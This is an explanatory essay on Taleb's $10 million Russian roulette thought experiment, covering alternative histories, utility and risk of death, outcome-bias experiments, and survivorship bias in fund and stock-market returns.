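# Taleb's $10 Million Russian Roulette and Judging Decisions by Alternative Histories

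## The thought experiment and what Taleb concludes from it

Taleb's $10 million Russian roulette is a thought experiment about how to judge a decision whose result depends on luck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American trader and essayist, presented it in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a book about people who mistake luck for skill. A rich man offers $10 million to anyone who will hold a revolver to his own head, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pull the trigger once. On average, five players in six survive and collect the money. Taleb argues that their winnings are a poor guide to whether they chose well, since the same choice could have killed them, and that a sensible judge considers everything that could have happened. The argument uses elementary probability and resembles arguments in philosophy, economics and the psychology of judgment.

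### The tycoon, the winner and the public

The story of the "eccentric (and bored)" tycoon takes up about a page of the second chapter, "A Bizarre Accounting Method". Taleb counts each chamber that might stop under the hammer as one course of events, so there are six, all equally likely. The player gets rich in five and dies in the sixth. Only one of the six happens. If the player survives, "some fatuous journalist" admires him, and his family, friends and neighbors may treat him as a role model. They see the wealth but don't know what produced it. Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories*, a blog post that reprints most of the passage, includes Taleb's criticism of his own industry. He writes that almost every executive he met in eighteen years on Wall Street judged results that chance had delivered.

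Taleb knew that industry as an options trader. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, so options traders price events that may never occur. By 2001 he had traded in New York and London, worked on the exchange floor in Chicago and founded Empirica Capital, a "crisis-hunting" fund. The Lebanese civil war had ruined his family, as the mathematics magazine *Plus* noted in its 2002 review. He had also lost a comrade to Russian roulette during that war, when both were teenagers, according to book excerptise's notes on the 2007 edition of *Fooled by Randomness*.

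### Probability, expected value and utility

If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the pulls are independent and each carries a 1/6 chance of death. The chance of surviving n pulls is (5/6)ⁿ, which is 5/6 for one pull, 25/36 or about 69 percent for two, and 48 percent for four. Someone who accepts the offer four times is therefore more likely than not to die. If the player spins only before the first pull, the risk rises with each empty chamber, from 1/6 to 1/5 to 1/4 and so on, and nobody survives the sixth pull.

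The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If death counts as zero dollars, one pull has an expected value of 5/6 × $10 million, about $8.3 million. That makes an absurd gamble look very good, because it treats the sixth history, in which the player dies, as only a missed payment. If death instead counts as a dollar loss, the bet breaks even when that loss is $50 million, since 1/6 × $50 million equals 5/6 × $10 million. However, few people could say what their own life is worth to them in dollars.

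Economists therefore work with utility, a number for how much a result is worth to the person who gets it. Utility need not rise in proportion to money; a tenth million usually adds less than the first. If death has a utility of 0, the player's present life has a utility of 1, and the prize would raise that to 1 + g, then playing has an expected utility of 5/6 × (1 + g) and refusing has a utility of 1. Playing is better only if g is greater than 1/5, which means the money must add more than a fifth of the difference in utility between death and his present life. Most financially comfortable people would presumably decline. A man who needs the money to save his child might not, and the thought experiment doesn't exclude him. Taleb's own preferences were unusual. In a later chapter of *Fooled by Randomness*, he writes that he dislikes financial risks far more than physical ones and would much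 prefer a dignified death to "a janitorial life".

Taleb calls the six courses of events that could have followed from the pull, including the one that did, "alternative histories". He calls the chance process behind them, here the revolver with its one bullet and its spin, the "generator". For an October 2001 talk at New York University, also titled *Fooled by Randomness*, he wrote that the observer of such a process "sees finite realizations, never the generating process itself". The finance scholar Philippe Jorion (2001) wrote in a review of the book for the magazine *Risk* that investors observe one actual track record, and that Taleb wants them to compare it with the other "sample paths" that could have occurred.

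Counting histories gives the right odds in the story only because the six are equally likely. Someone who counted only two, living and dying, would put the risk of death at one half. Of the winner's five unrealized histories, four also make him rich and one kills him. He got the most likely result, so the problem with his bet is the size of the possible loss, not that he won against the odds. Taleb credits this idea to the Greek lawgiver Solon in the opening of Part I, excerpted on Random House's page for *Fooled by Randomness*, where he writes that a high rate of success is no help "if failure is too costly to bear".

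### Possible worlds

Taleb names several precursors to his alternative histories. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God's mind contains infinitely many possible worlds, of which God made one real. The logician Saul Kripke used possible worlds to give meaning to "necessarily" and "possibly". Roughly, a statement is necessary if it holds in every possible world and possible if it holds in at least one. Book Summaries' *Fooled by Randomness* also lists the physicist Hugh Everett among Taleb's examples. In 1957, Everett proposed what became the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps branching and each possible outcome happens in some branch. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu treated an uncertain future as a list of "states of nature", exactly one of which will occur.

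These names probably date from a revision. In the 2001 edition's table of contents, "An Even More Vicious Roulette" comes directly after "Russian Roulette", but the notes on the 2007 edition list a section called "Possible Worlds" on page 24.

Arrow and Debreu's scheme fits the revolver best. Each position of the cylinder is a state of nature. Playing pays $10 million in five states and kills the player in the sixth, while declining leaves him as he was in all six. The argument requires only these outcomes and a probability for each state. Leibniz's and Kripke's possible worlds come without probabilities, and saying only that the player "possibly dies" is just as true of a man crossing the street. The argument also doesn't require Everett's branches to exist, because the 1/6 chance comes from the gun and the spin. Someone who believes in only one world has just as much reason to worry about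 the bullet.

### Judging the decision and valuing the money

Taleb draws two conclusions from the story without separating them. The first is that all six histories bear on whether the decision was a good one. The second is that $10 million from Russian roulette "does not have the same value" as $10 million from "the diligent and artful practice of dentistry". He calls this way of valuing money alternative accounting, and it explains the chapter's title. A reader can accept the first conclusion and still reject the second.

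Taleb calls his point about decisions a platitude, and earlier writers had made it too. It is less clear how strong he means it to be. In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, he writes that a decision cannot be judged "solely" by its outcome, which leaves the outcome some weight. In the version that book excerptise records, he measures a performance by the cost of the alternative and gives the results no weight. The stronger version is right for the revolver. Everyone knows the odds, so an empty click adds nothing to what a judge already knew about the choice. Later in the chapter, Taleb discusses the economist Robert Shiller, who had called the stock market overvalued. The journalist George Will challenged Shiller by pointing out that the market had since doubled. Taleb sides with Shiller, arguing that a single result cannot refute a view about probabilities. But nobody knew the market's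 odds in advance, and its doubling is at least weak evidence about them.

The alternative accounting begins at the end of chapter 1, in a section called "Your Dentist Is Rich, Very Rich". A janitor wins the lottery and ends up with more money than a dentist. Taleb then imagines both men living their lives over and over. Derek Sivers, in his notes on *Fooled by Randomness*, gives the janitor 999,999 lives with losing tickets and one with the winning ticket. The dentist's lives hardly vary: in some he drills teeth on Park Avenue and in others in a small town in the Catskills. The summary by vektor8891, also titled *Fooled by Randomness*, describes Taleb's notion of certainty as whatever is likely to recur across alternative histories, which includes the dentist's comfortable living. A $10 million prize, spread over the janitor's million lives, would come to $10 per life. On that measure the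 dentist is much richer, and book excerptise paraphrases Taleb as saying that the lottery winner "is really not rich".

That works for ranking careers but not for valuing a bank balance. If the roulette player puts his $10 million into government bonds and never plays again, and a dentist who has saved the same sum buys the same bonds, their fortunes face the same risks from then on. Shops take either man's money, and a bank has no reason to charge the player more for a loan secured on his bonds. Taleb half concedes this when he writes that the two sums "can buy the same goods", but he adds that one depends more on randomness, which is no longer true once the player has stopped.

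The source of the money does matter when other people draw conclusions from it. A dentist's savings are decent evidence of skill and years of work, and Jorion agrees that luck plays a minor role in dentistry, whereas it probably overwhelms skill among traders who bet a firm's own money. The player's $10 million is evidence only that he pulled a trigger and lived. His admirers also have a more practical reason to care about the source, because a nephew who copies him faces the same one-in-six chance of death that his uncle did.

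The source of a fortune also matters if the winner keeps playing. John, a bond trader in the book, has $16 million. According to Book Summaries, he keeps $14 million of it in his own trades with leverage of 3.5 to 1, meaning he borrows to hold positions several times larger than his capital. If the positions are worth 3.5 times his stake, a fall of about 29 percent wipes out the stake. Market losses ruin him in the summer of 1998. John's $16 million was worth less than a dentist's $16 million in bonds because most of it was still at risk.

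"Dependence on randomness" is a coarse label because it covers both the lottery and Russian roulette, which are nearly opposite bets. A lottery player almost always loses a little, so someone who copies a lottery winner risks only the price of a ticket. A roulette player usually wins but dies if he loses.

### The hidden barrel

Taleb says that reality is "far more vicious than Russian roulette", in a passage that The Pequod Review quotes, and he gives two reasons. First, the bullet comes rarely. The revolver might have hundreds or thousands of chambers, and after a few dozen pulls people forget that it is loaded. Second, "one does not observe the barrel of reality", so people can play Russian roulette without knowing it and call it a "low risk" game, as he writes in the fuller extract in Safal Niveshak's *The Illusion of Security in Investing*.

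If a player spins the cylinder of a gun with 1,000 chambers and one bullet before each pull, the chance of surviving 25 pulls is 0.999²⁵, or 97.5 percent. The cumulative chance of death reaches one half only after about 693 pulls. That would take about 693 years at one pull a year, but less than three years for a trader who takes the equivalent risk every trading day.

Each pull of this gun is much less dangerous than a pull of the tycoon's. On the utility scale above, $10 million would need to improve the player's life by only about a tenth of one percent to justify a single pull, and plenty of sensible people who knew the odds would accept. So "more vicious" must refer to how little a player learns from surviving. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the gun holds one bullet in 1,000 chambers and that it holds no bullet at all. After 25 empty clicks, Bayes' rule (the standard formula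 for revising a probability in light of evidence) lowers his estimate that the gun is loaded from 50 percent to 49.4 percent. He would need nearly 3,000 clicks to get it down to 5 percent. The same 25 clicks are strong evidence against an ordinary six-chamber revolver, because a player would survive that many pulls only about once in a hundred tries. This may be part of why a safe run feels so reassuring.

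John's story shows how badly an expert can misjudge risk. Over seven years he earns his employers $250 million, and then he loses them more than $600 million in days. His firm's mathematician had calculated that such a loss should occur once in a period vastly longer than the age of the universe. It is far more likely that the model was wrong than that something so rare happened.

Taleb's own method is also harder to apply when the barrel is hidden. A judge can write down all six histories for the tycoon's revolver but has to imagine them for an unknown gun, and Jorion remarks that even this kind of exercise is limited by the brain's ability to concoct worst cases. People can also overestimate the risk. Taleb favored buying options, which can pay off handsomely in rare upheavals, because he thought they were generally too cheap. Jorion replied that much academic research had found the opposite,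 even over long periods, and that buying options is an expensive form of insurance. *Plus* reports that Taleb did very well out of the 1998 crash, but by his own argument one good year cannot settle whether options are generally too cheap.

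## Judging one decision apart from its result

### From six histories to a verdict

Listing the six histories isn't enough to decide whether to take the gamble. Five of the six are good, so a judge who only counted them would tell the player to go ahead. Many sensible choices also have mostly good outcomes and a few terrible ones. An operation that kills 8 percent of patients carries about the same risk as a revolver with one bullet in twelve or thirteen chambers, and patients often accept such an operation. These choices differ from the gamble in how much better their good histories are than declining.

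On the earlier utility scale, with death at 0 and present life at 1, the prize has to lift the player's life above 1.2 to justify playing. If no fortune could lift a person's life above some level M, then playing with a risk of death p is worth at most (1 − p) × M. This exceeds 1 only if p is below 1 − 1/M. If M is 1.15, the limit is about 13 percent. One pull of the tycoon's revolver carries a risk of 16.7 percent, so this person should refuse to play for any sum. He should also refuse a seven-chamber revolver, but he might consider one with eight chambers.

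Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, modeled such a limit in "On Making Life and Death Decisions" (1980), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagines a black pill that kills painlessly with probability p, and asks for the smallest payment that would persuade a person to swallow it. He first assigns each possible life a worth, w = c × (l/L)^η, where c is yearly spending beyond bare survival, l is the number of years the person goes on to live, L is the number he can expect, and η is the weight he puts on length of life. The utility of that life is −e^(−w/ρ), where ρ measures his tolerance for risk.

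Howard's example is a man of 25 who spends $20,000 a year. His η is 2, so he would want about 2 percent more spending to make up for a life 1 percent shorter. His ρ is $6,000, which means roughly that he would trade his present income for an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. He would want $243 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, as if his life were worth $2.43 million. His price rises in proportion to the risk until the risk reaches about one in a hundred, then faster, and becomes infinite at 10.3 percent. Howard remarks that no amount of money could get this man to play Russian roulette. He would refuse Taleb's $10 million even though, at the interest rate in the example, it would buy him an income of about $550,000 a year for life.

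The limit exists because the utility curve flattens toward an upper bound as wealth grows. If we add 1 to every utility so that death counts as 0, the man's present life has a utility of 0.897 and a life of unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, which makes his M about 1.11. A curve with no upper bound would put a price on every risk short of certain death, so Howard's refusal at any price depends on the assumption that money can improve a life only so much. It also depends on the man's circumstances. Someone who lived on $10,000 a year with the same $6,000 tolerance would have a limit well above one in six, and a large enough prize could tempt him.

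Howard wouldn't have banned the tycoon's offer. In his essay, he allows one adult to pay another to play Russian roulette, as long as the player can change his mind.

### An old rule that people break

These calculations leave out whether the gun goes off, because the player has to choose before he knows. Taleb calls this point a platitude, and it dates back to at least 1662, when Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained in their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", which he called "a very familiar elementary point".

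Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quoted both passages and then tested whether people follow the rule. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

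The decision had not changed, and it was reasonable on the figures given. Without surgery, the man could expect ten more years. With surgery, he had a 92 percent chance of fifteen, assuming the five extra years apply to those who survive. That averages 13.8 years, before counting the relief from pain. A patient who cared most about the next few years might still refuse, but his reasons would have to be ones he had before the operation, and they would be just as good if it succeeded.

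The same students saw both versions, spaced well apart, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. They rated the success higher in 44 percent of the matched pairs, the failure higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, though they had rated successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the results.

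Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money and a fair roulette wheel, which is closer to Taleb's revolver. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated the choice of the gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also lowered their rating of the choice of the sure $200, from 15.1 to 9.3, if they learned that the gamble would have won. These raters were considering an alternative history, but only the one the experimenters had told them about, whereas Taleb's method requires considering all of them, weighted by their odds.

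In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and then repeated the heart-surgery case with a much larger sample, 692 people from an online labor market instead of twenty students. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy their own earlier answer. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death. When the patient made the choice himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps are d = 1.10 and d = 0.77, where d is the gap divided by the ratings' standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large.

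Most participants in the replication thought that results *should* count. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people said that results probably or definitely should not count. They still favored the successes (d = 0.64), but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. So the study is strong evidence that results sway ratings, but much weaker evidence that people break a rule they accept. Some participants may have taken "the outcome" to include the risks known beforehand, which are reasonable to count. Others may reject Edwards's elementary point. Neither experiment included a version with no result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much death lowered them.

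### Lucky goals and unlucky managers

People who rate decisions in a questionnaire have nothing at stake, and they might be more careful when money and jobs are involved. Professional soccer offers a test because a few centimeters can separate a goal from a miss. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar. Of those, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article in The Conversation. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same spot and found no visible difference in how well the players had performed.

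The scorers nevertheless got much higher match ratings from sports journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The ratings are weaker evidence because a journalist may reasonably feel that a player who scored contributed more to the match. The extra playing time is harder to justify, because Gauriot and Page found that the scorers' expected performance in the next match didn't explain it. According to University of Technology Sydney (2019), Page's employer, a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the match and when the player wasn't yet established. Coaches can reasonably learn more from each shot by a newcomer, but they can learn almost nothing from which way a ball bounces off the post.

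Taking a shot is more a matter of execution than of decision, so the soccer study extends the laboratory finding. Gauriot and Page judge the coaches by economist Bengt Holmström's "informativeness principle", under which a result should be rewarded only as far as it is likely to indicate performance. This standard is more forgiving than Edwards's because results count whenever they carry information about performance.

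Football managers also lose their jobs over luck. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied five seasons of Europe's top five leagues and measured a manager's luck by injuries to key players on opposing teams. Luck affected who was fired, and its effect was larger at clubs that were falling short of their preseason targets. Bad luck accounted for most of that difference. A board under pressure from angry fans might fire an unlucky manager without thinking him incompetent, so the firings don't prove that directors misjudged anyone. However, Jedelhauser and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019) in which people punished unlucky workers even though they could see exactly how much effort each worker had made and how much was luck.

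In 2025 Jianbiao Li, Zenghui Liu and Xiaofei Niu reported that stimulating the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs and intentions, reduces outcome bias.

### When a result is evidence

In all the experiments with stated odds, the judge knows everything the decider knew. In ordinary life the judge usually doesn't, and then ignoring the result is itself a mistake. Baron and Hershey distinguish "actor information", which only the decider had, from "joint information", which decider and judge share, and "judge information", which only the judge has and which includes the result. A result can properly change our opinion of a decision by giving evidence about the actor information. If a patient dies and we don't know what the surgeon saw on the scans, the death makes it more likely that the surgeon ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey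 accept that a space-shuttle accident is a fair reason to suspect bad decisions when we know nothing else. They add that results are especially useful when the decider has a motive to mislead.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Where disasters are rare, one failure can be stronger evidence than a long run of successes. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of surgeon, one who loses 2 percent of patients and one who loses 20 percent, and we don't know which kind we have. After a single death, the probability that we have the worse kind rises from 50 percent to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91 percent. A hospital would be foolish to ignore that death. If the first patient lives instead, the probability falls only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or 45 percent, and it takes about fifteen survivors in a row to bring it below 5 percent.

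The death changes our view of the surgeon more than our view of whoever chose him. A patient who couldn't tell the two kinds of surgeon apart faced an 11 percent risk when he agreed to the operation, and that risk determines how reasonable his choice was. His brother, who needs the same operation next month, now faces a risk of about 18 percent with the same surgeon and should probably look elsewhere. People easily confuse judging the past decision with learning for the next one because the same bad news prompts both.

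Baron and Hershey's last experiment shows this confusion. They asked 111 students to imagine another student who draws cards for both of them, winning $20 each if the card is red. One deck is half red and half black, and the other is a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the other student draws from the mystery deck, wins, switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another, he makes the same choices and loses both times. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to keep drawing from it and a black card is a reason to switch, so the loser made the better second choice. Yet many people overlooked this evidence about the deck and judged the player by his results. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

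Researchers have disagreed about how far results justify a judgment. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized studies that showed people judging by results but did not establish that this was a bias in those cases. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent means arguing that because rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, it must have rained. The probabilistic version would be to argue that because good decisions usually lead to good results, and this result was good, the decision was probably good.

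A good result doesn't prove that a decision was good, because a bad decision may lead to good results just as often. But Hershey and Baron are right that a good result makes it more likely that the decision was good, provided good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people judge decisions by their results without first settling whether it is wrong to do so. That seems fair, though it leaves open how people should judge decisions.

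### Known guns and hidden ones

Unlike a death in surgery, survival in Russian roulette is no evidence about the person being judged, because a wise player and a fool both survive five times in six. Taleb's rule of ignoring results is therefore safest in the example he uses to teach it, where the risks are visible to "anyone capable of multiplying and dividing by six" (quoted in WIST, 2025). But his real targets are traders and executives, and anyone who ignores their results may have little else to judge them by.

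Alex Kozinski, a US appeals judge, pressed this point when he reviewed the book for the *Wilson Quarterly*. Taleb had written that he didn't think every rich man was an idiot, but that without much more information he preferred to reserve judgment because "it is safer". Kozinski answered that reserving judgment isn't safe either, because good information takes time and money to get, opportunities pass, and ignoring the most obvious inference from success can also lead to errors. An investor who has to pick a fund manager this month, for example, can't wait until the process behind each manager's returns becomes visible.

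Kozinski is right that the investor must infer something, but it may be a mistake to infer skill from a good record. Suppose a careful trader makes a profit in 70 percent of years and never has a disastrous loss. A reckless trader sells insurance against market crashes, making a profit in 95 percent of years and losing the whole account in the other 5 percent. If both kinds are equally common, five profitable years in a row raise the probability that a trader is reckless from 50 to 82 percent, because the reckless strategy produces such records far more often. If the reckless traders were instead clumsy ones who made a profit in 40 percent of years, the same record would raise the probability that a trader is careful from 50 to 94 percent.

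The record is evidence in both cases, but what it supports depends on which possible explanations the judge considered. He can't list equally likely outcomes, as he could with the revolver's six chambers, but he can ask what other strategies would have produced the same five years of results and how each of them loses money. He can often learn more from the trader's positions than from waiting for a sixth year.

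## Why the visible winners mislead

### The yearly players

An investor considering a trader with five good years should also ask how he came to hear of that trader. It was probably because of those five years, and nobody told him about the traders who had gone broke.

In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Taleb imagines a crowd of 25-year-olds who play Russian roulette once a year until they turn 50. Each player's chance of surviving all 25 pulls is (5/6)²⁵, or about 1.05 percent. If 10,000 people start, about 105 reach 50, each with $250 million, and the other 9,895 or so die.

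The number of winners depends on the number of players. Ten players would probably all die, 100 would have a 65 percent chance of at least one survivor, 10,000 would have about 105 survivors, and a million would have more than 10,000. The survivors are no better at roulette than the players who died, so a journalist could interview all 105 about their habits and learn nothing about how to survive.

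We can learn something from the number of survivors once we know how many people started. Luck alone would leave between about 85 and 125 survivors in roughly 19 out of 20 groups of 10,000, so 300 survivors would be a reason to check whether the guns had been tampered with or were faulty.

### Ten thousand fund managers

Later in *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb repeats the exercise with imaginary fund managers. Each has an even chance of making or losing money in any year, and whoever has a losing year leaves the business. Of 10,000 who start, about 313 have five winning years in a row. Taleb then makes the managers incompetent, with only a 45 percent chance of a winning year, and 184 or 185 still win five years in a row.

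About 17,000 of these worse managers would produce as many perfect records as 10,000 coin-tossers, roughly 300. Someone who sees only those 300 managers can't tell which group they came from, and if they came from the worse group, each still has a 55 percent chance of losing money next year.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the failures. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb calls the missing part "silent evidence" and retells Cicero's story of Diagoras. Diagoras was shown portraits of worshippers who had prayed and survived a shipwreck, and he asked where the portraits were of those who had prayed and drowned.

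Researchers can measure the bias if the failures left records. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every mutual fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate its return. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, which uses a data set compiled by Mark Carhart, puts the bias at 0.07 percent a year in one-year samples and 1 percent a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to disappear after several bad years, so a short sample loses few of them.

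### Countries as alternative histories

Leaving out failures can also make risk look more rewarding than it is. Suppose two kinds of stock both return zero on average. Over a year, a calm stock is equally likely to gain or lose 10 percent, and a wild one is equally likely to gain or lose 60 percent. If the exchange removes any stock that loses more than half its value, the calm stocks all survive and still average zero, but the surviving wild ones have all gained 60 percent. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed that studying only surviving securities generally creates a false link between risk and return. They applied the result to the "equity premium puzzle", the question of why American stocks have returned so much more than safe assets.

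A whole stock market can fail too. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s, which Jorion later described as alternative sample paths. Between 1921 and 1996, American stocks rose 4.3 percent a year after inflation, more than those of any other country. The median for the others was 0.8 percent. Without dividends, an investment compounded over 75 years grows to about 24 times its original value at the American rate and less than twice at the median rate. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, lists the financial crises, political upheaval, expropriation and wars that interrupted the other markets. It also notes that American stocks were only about as volatile as the average market, so larger swings do not explain their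 higher return.

Researchers dispute how much of the American return was luck. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argued that a large survival bias would require an implausibly high chance that a market fails. By a rough calculation, if failed markets pay nothing and survivors grow at 4.3 percent a year, investors across all markets would average 0.8 percent a year over 75 years only if about twelve of every thirteen markets failed.

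That answers the claim that the United States looks good because other markets failed. But even if none had failed, the best of 39 markets would probably have done better than anyone could reasonably expect. The comparison also treats all 39 countries as if they faced the same odds, when some may have had better laws or safer borders from the start.

Judging stocks only by the United States, the winner, exaggerates growth a little and hides almost all the risk of a loss. Taleb had mocked the belief that stocks always rise over any 20-year period. In a 2020 paper, Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty simulated a million 30-year investments from the records of 39 developed countries. As LeCompte summarizes their results, an investor had a 12.1 percent chance of losing money after inflation, compared with almost none on American data alone. A dollar grew to $7.34 in the pooled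 sample and $8.03 in the American one.

### Simulating funds that only break even

Researchers can simulate alternative histories for mutual funds by computer. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used 3,156 actively managed American stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio, and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns. This left a fund with the same ups and downs but an alpha of zero.

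To make an alternative history, they drew 273 months at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They used the same draw for all the funds because funds tend to rise and fall together. They did this 10,000 times and compared the funds' t-statistics in these histories with the real ones. The t-statistic is a fund's alpha divided by its standard error, so the same alpha counts for less when the record is short or erratic.

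| Rank among the funds | Simulated average | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

When returns are measured after fees, an alpha of zero means a manager has just enough skill to cover them. The best 1 percent of real funds, about 32 of them, did about as well as the luckiest 1 percent in simulations where every manager had exactly that much skill. Most of the other funds did worse than their simulated counterparts. The funds' combined assets trailed the passive portfolios by 0.8 to 1 percent a year, a shortfall small enough that a long sample without the dead funds could have hidden all of it.

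Before fees, the real funds had more extreme results, both good and bad, than luck would predict, apparently because some managers had skill and others did harm. Fama and French estimated that fewer than 16 percent of funds beat their passive portfolios by more than 1.25 percent a year before fees, and only about 2.3 percent by more than 2.5 percent. The evidence for skill is only suggestive, since the real 95th percentile was higher than in 92 percent of the simulated histories, so luck alone would match it about one time in twelve.

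Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can miss skilled managers. A fund with 23 months of real returns might appear in as few as 11 months of a simulated history, and estimates from so few months vary wildly, which makes luck look more powerful than it is. They also tested a rival method by Kosowski and colleagues (2006), which resamples each fund separately, and found that it detects skilled managers far too often when there are none. After they corrected Fama and French's method, the evidence for skill fell between the findings of the two original studies.

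### Why the very best may be worse

The funds at least followed broadly similar strategies. When people take very different risks, those at the top of a ranking can be the worst ones to copy. Suppose 10,000 dentists started work in the same year as the 10,000 roulette players. Twenty-five years later, the 105 richest people in the combined group would almost certainly all be roulette players, and a ranking by wealth would leave out the players who had died. The organization theorist James March found something similar in a 1991 model of competition. When there are enough competitors, the winner is likely to be whoever took the most variable gamble, even if his average result is poor.

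Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) showed that the most successful people can be less able than those just below them. In their model, a result depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success. Suppose half of all musicians work in a genre where a few songs go viral more or less at random, and the other half work in one where sales follow ability. The biggest hits come from the viral genre, and their makers have average ability. The most able musicians from the steadier genre rank just below them.

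*A normative theory of luck* (2023) reports a test of this idea on 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single. A record company would have done better to sign these acts than those in the top 20, though this doesn't prove that the top acts had less talent, since a chart position also depends on promotion and fashion.

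The same reversal can appear when people pass through one selection after another. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall, even if skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

### Choosing which histories to count

Jorion accepted Taleb's alternative paths as "a useful method to evaluate the effect of randomness", but he thought most of the book's ideas were not new. Finance scholars already knew how much chance affected managers' records, and this knowledge had laid the groundwork for index funds, which hold the whole market. They had also studied survival, and Jorion cited work by Brown and colleagues and his own work with Goetzmann. He also saw no difference between Taleb's way of managing risk, imagining the worst loss in some scenarios, and the "stress tests" that risk managers already used.

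Jorion argued against buying options by citing research that found them overpriced and the example of Warren Buffett, then the richest investor in the United States, who sells insurance when the price is right. Buffett is weak evidence because he is the kind of visible winner that Jorion had agreed to distrust. The research is better evidence, but it could still mislead if the years it covers had fewer crashes than investors should have expected.

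Unlike the chambers of a revolver, the alternative histories of a real decision come with no agreed list or probabilities, so anyone judging the decision has to choose a model, and that choice can determine the answer. Fama and French, for example, produced 10,000 simulated histories by rearranging months that actually occurred. If a fund sold insurance against a kind of crash that never came between 1984 and 2006, that crash is missing from every simulated history too, and the premiums the fund collected look like skill.

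A model can also lead us to underestimate survivors. Suppose half of the 10,000 yearly players have empty guns and don't know it. About 5,052 people now reach 50, and 99 percent of them have empty guns. These survivors do differ from the dead, and a nephew who borrows his surviving uncle's gun is fairly safe. Stambaugh argues in *Inference about Survivors* that the usual correction for survival in investments is generally too severe. It is justified only if we assume that all assets, whether or not they survived, had the same expected return, as if every player held the same gun, and that we knew nothing about that return beforehand.

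### What the survivor may conclude

Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet and that it is empty. He watches one player spin the cylinder and pull the trigger ten times without the gun firing. The probability of this is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent, if the gun is loaded, and 100 percent if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gun is loaded falls from 50 percent to 0.16 / (0.16 + 1), or about 14 percent.

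It is less obvious that the player may reason in the same way, since he could not have observed any other result. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised this problem for disasters that could have wiped out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of past events that we cannot find in the record because they would have left nobody to look for them.

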